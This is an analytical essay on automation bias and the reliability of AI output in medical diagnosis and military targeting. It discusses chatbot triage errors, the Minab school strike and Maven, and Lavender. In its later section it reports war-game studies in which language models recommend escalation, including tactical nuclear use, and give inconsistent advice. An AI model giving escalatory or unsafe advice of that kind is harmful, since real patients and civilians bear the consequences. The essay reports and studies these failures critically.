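The 52% is the share of unsafe replies among the emergencies, not among all cases. People with an obvious emergency may also call an ambulance without asking a chatbot. But the clinicians wrote complete descriptions, and real patients leave gaps. If a patient omitted an important symptom, the model could understate the urgency of the others.

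### A case of bromide poisoning

In August 2025, Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues described in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases a 60-year-old man who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

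His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He became increasingly paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

The doctors documented the injury and its cause well, but they never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that the man had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

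Their attempt shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not that the man received one. His wording was probably different, and even the same question could have produced a different reply. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so he may have read a true statement and applied it to food. He may also have ignored a warning. The case is good evidence that someone can be badly hurt by acting on what they take from a chatbot, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot told him to eat bromide.

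### When doctors follow wrong advice

Doctors know far more than patients about what a plausible answer looks like, and some are now trained to use language models. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a test of whether such doctors would still accept a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

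The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

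Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three, despite the errors in the advice. Some of these doctors may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

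The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the help that the other doctors got from correct recommendations rather than harm from wrong ones. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose clinically significant errors and put them in half of the cases. The result is still good evidence that a short course does not fully protect doctors from a model's mistakes.

Experience doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong AI suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists was 79.7% when the suggestion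 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Those suggestions were simulated and consisted only of a category, with no persuasive prose. Many people worry that a language model's fluent explanations make automation bias worse, but none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

A follow-up trial suggests that doctors do better when they can see which recommendations are doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a percentage with a red, amber or green light. The percentage averaged accuracy ratings from three models of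 different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial can't show which cue helped. The lights may also work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations and other models may have found those easy to spot. Models would be less likely to flag an error they would have made themselves, and models from different companies share many errors.

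Showing doctors the model's reasoning is another possible safeguard, but the evidence conflicts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors attempted a diagnosis, saw a model's output and tried again. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. The estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 46, interval 6 to almost 5,900), so only its direction is informative. The doctors also tended to rate the biased outputs as neutral or poor. Some may have sensed that the output was unreliable without having a better diagnosis.

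### When doctors gain little from good advice

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a model's correct advice. In the trial that people most often cite for this, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

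The trial doesn't establish that the doctors saw the right answers and dismissed them. The researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with a prompt they had refined beforehand. The doctors wrote their own questions, and 14 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had previously used it less than once a month or never, so they may have received worse answers than the researchers did. The 92% also comes from only three runs on the same six cases.

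Clearer evidence of neglected advice comes from radiology, though it concerns an image-reading program rather than a language model. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays together with the program's probabilities for various diseases. As Bean and colleagues note, the radiologists did no better with the program than without it, and the program alone did better. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. Showing people a probability therefore does not ensure that they use it well.

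Doctors have gained more in some later trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites one trial that found a modest improvement with GPT-4 and others suggesting that the benefit depends on training or on how doctors and the model work together.

One experiment measured both the benefit of an AI assistant and the risk that doctors would rely on it too much. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

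When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. A misleading case can lead a doctor and a model to the same error independently, so counting every shared mistake as automation bias would exaggerate the problem. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence, but it could be due to chance.

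One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors had no reference sources in either condition, so the assistant may have helped them more than it would in an ordinary clinic.

### How to read a ranked list of diagnoses

Doctors often use a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A language model can write one in seconds, with the most likely condition first. That condition may still be improbable, and the right diagnosis may not be on the list.

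The order in which a model lists possible conditions may not be based on a probability for each one. The model writes the list token by token, like any other text, unless the product's makers add a separate step to calculate and sort those probabilities.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how such lists affect doctors. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the others a single diagnosis, a list of five in order of likelihood, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

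The first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was right in 13 of the 20 cases. The right diagnosis was further down the list in three cases and absent in four. A radiologist who correctly rejected the first diagnosis and then assumed the answer must be one of the other four would have been wrong in four of the remaining seven cases.

Radiologists who saw the lists of diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63.3% of cases if GPT-4's explanation was otherwise correct and in 80.0% if the explanation was wrong too. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, the figures were 25.0% and 30.6%. When its step-by-step reasoning was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis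 as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases.

This is weaker evidence that lists lead doctors into error than it looks, because the groups were not judging the same mistakes. GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases when it wrote lists, on five when it gave a single diagnosis and on four when it reasoned step by step. The extra errors in the lists may have been harder to recognise, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

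Published failure rates for such lists also need careful reading. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 standard cases in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, every model failed on more than 80% of the questions that asked for a differential diagnosis. However, the researchers counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a list could rank the right diagnosis first and still fail because it left out another reasonable possibility.

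A ranked list of diagnoses is most useful when a doctor treats it as a set of possibilities to test. The doctor can order the test that best separates the first two and ask which dangerous condition is missing. Cusacovich and colleagues had this use in mind when they counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the doctor's top three as a success. The assistant's benefit was smaller when only the doctor's first choice counted, and could have been due to chance.

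### What a model means by "rare"

Patients also need to know how likely a side effect is. The European Commission recommends fixed meanings for the words that drug labels use to describe how often side effects occur. According to Vanderbilt Health, a "rare" side effect affects up to 1 in 1,000 people, and a "common" one affects up to 1 in 10.

In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what such words mean, using questions that a patient might ask (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025). The table compares the models' averages with the Commission's definitions and with average human estimates from earlier research.

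| Word | Official definition | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 64.8% | 60.1% |

If 10,000 people take a drug, a rare side effect should affect at most ten of them. The models' average estimate for "rare" would put the number at 420. Estimates also differed widely between models, with "common" put at 16.5% by Claude and 65.5% by Gemini.

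The models' answers are closer to ordinary usage than to the official definitions, as we should expect from systems trained on ordinary writing. That might help a judge who wants a word's ordinary meaning, but a patient reading a drug label needs the definition the label uses. A model that produces likely text gives the patient the wrong definition.

People also vary widely in how they interpret words for probability. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that people's average estimate for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. In 10 of 12 samples, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words.

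When the researchers did not require numbers, ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its replies, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. All except Gemini left out numbers much more often when the question sounded anxious.

No patients took part, so nobody knows how many people have refused a useful drug because a chatbot overstated its risks. A patient can avoid the problem by checking the frequency on the label, or by giving the chatbot the label and asking for the official definition.

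### Words that nobody said

People who ask a chatbot for advice know that a program wrote the reply, but someone who reads a medical record may assume it contains what the patient and doctor said, when a program may have predicted some of the words.

Speech-recognition models such as OpenAI's Whisper produce text token by token. The recording affects the probability of each token, but during a pause or unclear speech the model can still output a likely continuation of the text. Allison Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe about 13,000 short recordings and reported in 2024 that around 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false claims about people.

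The problem was somewhat more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses in speech. The recordings were research interviews, so the 1% does not measure the error rate of a medical product.

Hospitals do use such products, however. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. It also reported that the tool deleted the original recordings, for what the company said were data safety reasons. Doctors can compare a note with their memory of the visit if they sign it soon afterward, but with the recording deleted, a doctor who reads the note a year later has nothing to compare it with.

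Many tools also use a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note, and that model can add or omit something too. If the final note records no allergies, the patient may have said so, or the speech model or the language model may have added it. A doctor who approved the note without reading it properly would share the blame for an error. Neither Koenecke's team nor the Associated Press traced an injury to an invented phrase, so the danger to patients is plausible but unmeasured. Keeping the recording until the doctor and patient have both read the note would make such errors much easier to find.

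### Compared with what?

Supporters of medical AI object that these studies often compare it with an ideal doctor. Someone without a chatbot might get no advice, search the web, or wait weeks for a ten-minute appointment. The objection is fair, because a tool that makes mistakes can still improve on what people have now.

The Oxford experiment compared chatbots directly with web search, and the chatbots of 2024 did no better, though the control group also included people who relied on their own knowledge. Newer models might do better, but someone would have to test them with real users. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who have no access to a doctor, since every participant lived in a country with a national health service.

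The best evidence on busy clinicians comes from a 2025 study by Robert Korom and colleagues of 39,849 visits to 15 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health. Some of the clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that reviewed their decisions during the visit and warned them about possible errors. Independent doctors who examined a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

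Unlike most of the other studies, this one followed real patients. When staff later asked the patients how they were, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore shows fewer errors in the records but no clear change in patients' health. OpenAI helped carry it out, so an independent replication would be valuable.

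The choice of comparison may also help explain why the trials with doctors disagree. GPT-4 added almost nothing when Goh and colleagues let the control group use its normal reference sources, while the Spanish doctors, who had none, gained 12 points from their assistant. The trials differed in other ways too, but a hospital that already pays for good reference sources should expect a gain of less than 12 points.

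If a chatbot improves results on average, that can justify offering it to patients, but it gives a patient no reason to trust a particular reply. If the chatbot wrongly sends a patient to hospital, the patient usually loses some time and money and adds to the hospital's workload, but if it wrongly tells the patient to wait, the patient may lose the chance of treatment. When symptoms could be serious, it is therefore most important to check a reassuring answer with a nurse or doctor, even if the chatbot is usually right.

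## Military use: ranked targets and recommended actions

Armed forces now use software to find possible targets, rank them and summarise what is known about them. A commander who approves a strike on the wrong building can't undo it, so any check has to come before the launch, whereas a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion can often change the treatment when the patient fails to improve. News reports often call all of these military programs AI, but only some are language models, and results from different kinds of program mean different things.

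### What the software calculates

A classifier gives a person or an object a score for how closely it resembles examples that people have labelled. An image classifier might give a shape in a satellite photograph a score of 92 out of 100 for "military lorry". That score is a 92% probability only if the classifier is well calibrated. Even then, it doesn't indicate who is inside the lorry or whether a school is next to it.

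Other software merges records from many sources, shows them on one map and ranks the sites by importance. A naval headquarters would normally rank above a storage shed. But the rank depends on the site's recorded use, and the record may be old. Suppose 3% of military sites change their use each year. After ten years without an update, the chance that a record is still right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. If the ranking formula leaves out the date of the last check, a ten-year-old record of a headquarters ranks as high as one from last week.

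A language model can summarise intelligence documents or propose actions. An accurate summary will repeat any error that all the documents share, and it can leave out the one document that contradicts the others. A proposed action is one sample from the model's output distribution, like any other reply.

| Software | Typical result | What a user may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "Score: 92" | The result has a 92% chance of being right |
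| Ranking software | "Priority 1" | Someone has recently confirmed what the site is |
| Language model | A summary or a proposed action | The summary is complete, or the model would propose the same action again |

One product can combine all of these functions, which makes it harder for users to know what produced a given result.

### Lavender and the scoring of people

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as targets. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender gave almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

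According to the officers, the program learned the features of known members and looked for the same features in other people. These included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. This describes a classifier, and nobody reported that Lavender was a language model.

Scores become a list of targets only when someone chooses a cut-off. The officers said the army moved the cut-off during the war, and that at its longest the list contained about 37,000 people. One source said the developers had counted employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry as Hamas operatives in the training data, which would have raised the scores of civilians who communicated in similar ways.

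The army reportedly approved wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had links to the armed groups. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be on the list by mistake, and the sample could not show which ones. Officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man with the same name as a militant or with a militant's old phone.

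Suppose a classifier scores a million people, of whom 30,000 are militants, and flags everyone above a cut-off. It flags 90% of the militants and 1% of everyone else. It classifies 98.7% of people correctly, yet 9,700 of the 36,700 people it flags, or 26%, are not militants. If a commander lowers the cut-off to get a longer list, the classifier might flag 95% of the militants and 3% of everyone else. Just over half of the people flagged would then not be militants. An accuracy figure from a sample therefore applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample.

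The Israeli army denied the report, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it had approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The dispute is partly about what to call the program, but more importantly about what the analysts did. A wrong score could do limited harm if they examined independent evidence about each person, but if they spent 20 seconds confirming that the person was male, the score in effect determined the decision. The army has not published the scores or the review records that could settle the question.

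### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, estimates that at least 157 people died at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

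The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. The images also showed public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency sent Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, data that still labelled the building a military target. Officers there used those data to set the coordinates.

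The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least one analyst in the American intelligence system had noticed the change and wrote a note about it in 2019. The note was in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting, which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

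Old satellite images don't fully explain the mistake. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a finding that targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. Those images would date from around 2019, yet commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. Either the military's images were older or less clear than the commercial ones, or someone looked at them without noticing what had changed.

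Staff had several opportunities to catch the error. Officers at Centcom are supposed to check what other agencies send them and to compare old records with newer images. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) adds that legal advisers review each proposed target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. But a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will assess the strike on that basis. If every reviewer relies on the same wrong entry, several approvals provide little more protection than one.

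A computer comparison of old and new images might have exposed the change. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers normally check the targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to ask, so the procedure was least likely to catch this kind of error.

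### Too little time and too few people

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and working out how they fitted the operation's aims. Before this attack, they did much of that work in several minutes with Palantir's Maven Smart System.

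Cuts had also removed many of the people whose job was to look for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Centcom's civilian-protection team shrank from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

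Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such a review was not required but had become routine in recent years. It might have revealed the school, since public sources showed it, but the officials could not say whether it would have been enough.

### What people expected Maven to do

Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, displays them to commanders and helps plan strikes. The Washington Post reports that while planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Staff entered a site in Minab under its old classification as a naval base, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

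The officials in the inquiry said that some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which the officials considered an overreliance on AI. They did not know why the staff expected this. If Maven could not flag such problems reliably, or at all, the lack of a warning about Minab did not show that the record had been checked and was current.

Palantir replied that neither the quality of the data nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. A user at Centcom would learn about the program from its screen and from colleagues, and might never have read the contract.

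After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software can help with the problem, and that the version used in February had weaker checks or none of this kind. It doesn't show how many bad targets the new version would miss or how many good ones it would flag.

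### Warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

In July 2026, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting databases contained warnings that some records on Iran were badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. This account, which Cohen (2026) repeats in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, makes it harder to blame the strike on a missing warning. Two of the sources said the commanders had acted for "expediency", in a rush to produce targets, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

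*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that analysts gave priority to updating records of mobile and more threatening targets, which left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified. This order was reasonable for tracking missile launchers, which move, but the use of a fixed building can also change, as when it becomes a school with a fence, a playground and several hundred pupils.

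Both accounts could be true. A warning in a database may have reached a senior commander while other staff saw an entry in Maven with no warning and assumed it was current. Or the officials may disagree about what went wrong. Better warnings would help prevent another such strike if staff relied on the absence of a warning. But if commanders saw warnings and approved the targets anyway, more warnings would do little good unless someone could stop a strike until an analyst had rechecked the record.

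### Why the March and later reports disagree

The first reports blamed people. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, especially the analysts who had missed the changes in satellite images or failed to add public information about the school to the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

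The later reports contradict this less directly than their headlines suggest. The March reports dealt mainly with whether a program had misidentified the building, and there is still no evidence that one did. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg months later added that some staff had relied on a program to catch mistakes in the data. People can make the original error and then miss it because they expect software to find it.

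The later account has the advantage that its sources took part in the inquiry, while the March findings were preliminary. But those sources were all anonymous and said they could share only some of what they knew. People inside a military command may also have an interest in spreading the blame to a contractor, just as a contractor has an interest in blaming the data.

Publishing the inquiry could resolve some of this, but the Pentagon does not seem to have done so. Members of Congress say an officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April. A US official told CNN that the report had been delayed since then because investigators needed to examine failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. No news of a release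 had appeared by early December.

Cohen also reports that the Pentagon had not ordered a standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. An official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, but CNN's sources said both could have been done at the same time. Commanders were still choosing targets in Iran without a full account of what had gone wrong in Minab.

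A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, as the Hindustan Times notes. It concerns the United States' duty to check the target, which would be the same whether an officer or a program had proposed it.

### What is known about Claude's role

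Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's language model, but reports differ on what Claude did and do not establish that the strike was a language model's mistake. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as a tool for scanning and summarising documents. The Washington Post attributes the suggested targets, coordinates and priorities to Maven, and says that combining it with Claude sped up the campaign.

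The Decoder, summarising earlier reports, states that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. This conflicts with the New York Times' description of Claude's function. The confusion may arise because Maven contains Claude, so a writer can easily credit Claude with everything Maven produces. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Washington Post.

No public evidence shows that the strike happened because someone misread a language model's output. Nobody has published a summary, recommendation or conversation in which Claude described the school as a naval facility. Even if such a summary existed, it might have accurately copied a false database record, which would not be a hallucination. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some staff reportedly relied on Maven to warn them about old data.

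People made much the same mistake long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and thought the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin. This kind of error can therefore happen without software, though software can give people another reason to believe that someone else has done the checking.

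### When a model recommends an action

Language models have a more direct role when officers ask them what to do. Researchers have studied this with simulated crises, similar to the war games that armed forces use for training. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth asked five models to advise the United States in an imaginary confrontation with China over Taiwan. Earlier tests had made models choose from a fixed list of actions, but these models could answer in their own words, as an officer would probably want.

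The researchers sent the same request repeatedly and compared the replies with a measure called BERTScore. It turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, then matches it with the most similar token in the other reply. If the average similarity is high, the two replies probably mean much the same thing. The researchers subtracted the similarity from 1 to get an inconsistency score, which they averaged over all pairs of replies. They first tested the measure on ordinary questions and found that it responded more to changes in meaning than in wording.

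Each of the five models gave replies that differed in substance, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. The inconsistency remained when the researchers removed the countries' names and when they changed the temperature. For most models, rewording the request without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency, even at temperature 0, than random sampling had caused with a fixed wording. Two officers who phrased the same question differently might therefore get different plans.

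The experiment does not show that the plans were bad, because several responses to a crisis may be reasonable, and human advisers disagree too. A related 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a war game about the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in the specific actions they chose, and the models could be more aggressive. When human advisers disagree, a commander can ask them to debate, but someone who reads only one reply from a model may not know that it could have recommended something else.

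These models have since been replaced, and newer tests have mostly measured how aggressive models are, not whether they give the same answer when asked the same question again. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues published a benchmark of 400 foreign policy scenarios and found that some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, so the choice of supplier could affect the advice.

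In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. This also suggests that a detail of the setting can change what a model recommends, although a deadline changes the situation as well as the wording.

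Twenty-one games are too few to estimate rates precisely, and a model that plays a leader in an invented crisis may behave differently when it assists a real leader. The 95% figure comes from games with one particular set of rules, and is not the chance that a model would advise a government to use nuclear weapons. None of these experiments tested whether officers would follow a model's advice.

### Who follows the machine

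In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task in which they had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After giving a first answer, some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their minds. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

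Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the description of the adviser also affected whether participants changed their answers.

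The result is a reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI will protect officers from its mistakes. It fits the trial in Pakistan, where doctors did worse with flawed recommendations even after a 20-hour course. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people to learn about AI. Those who already knew more may have differed in other ways, such as education or interest in technology, so we can't infer from the curve what a particular course would do.

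The participants were also members of the public, not trained officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Officers have more practice at the task, but they may be under orders to act quickly. The participants received advice about one aircraft at a time, whereas Centcom had to approve more than a thousand targets.

### Whether faster analysis leaves time for review

The case for these tools is stronger than the Minab strike suggests. Analysts can't read every document or compare every new satellite image with an old one, but software can make a first pass through far more of them. It could search public maps and business listings for schools near each target and pass any match to a person. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings would have found the school in Minab. A tool that did this reliably would have helped more than another tired reviewer checking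 the same database entry.

People under pressure can also make worse judgments than the machine. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. Neither a person nor a machine is the safer judge in every case, and having one check the other is most useful when they rely on different evidence.

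Speed helps civilians only if commanders use the time it saves for checking targets. Suppose ten analysts need half an hour to verify each target. A list of 1,000 targets would take them 50 hours. If software gathers the images and documents for them and cuts the time to 15 minutes, they can finish in 25 hours. But if a commander wants the whole list in ten hours, the analysts have only six minutes for each target, less than half the time they need even with the software, and most of the checks will be incomplete.

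The reporting on Iran suggests that commanders used much of AI's speed to strike more targets sooner. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He said speed was an advantage because it let American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. This is a military benefit, and a slower campaign might have exposed American forces and other civilians to more Iranian missiles. But the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people have less time to review the targets.

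A human signature is therefore weak evidence that a person checked the target. Even a reviewer who knows the date of the record and has time to compare it with another source needs the power to delay a strike. If CNN's account is right, that power may have been missing in Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

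Before a war starts, armed forces could measure how well their reviewers catch errors. In an exercise, trainers could put known errors into a list of targets, such as a school still listed as the military base it used to be, and count how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. If they caught 90% of the errors with half an hour per target and 20% with six minutes, a commander would know to expect far more missed errors under the shorter deadline. Trainers could also switch off the software's warnings for some of the errors, to see how many reviewers take the absence of a warning as proof that the record is current.
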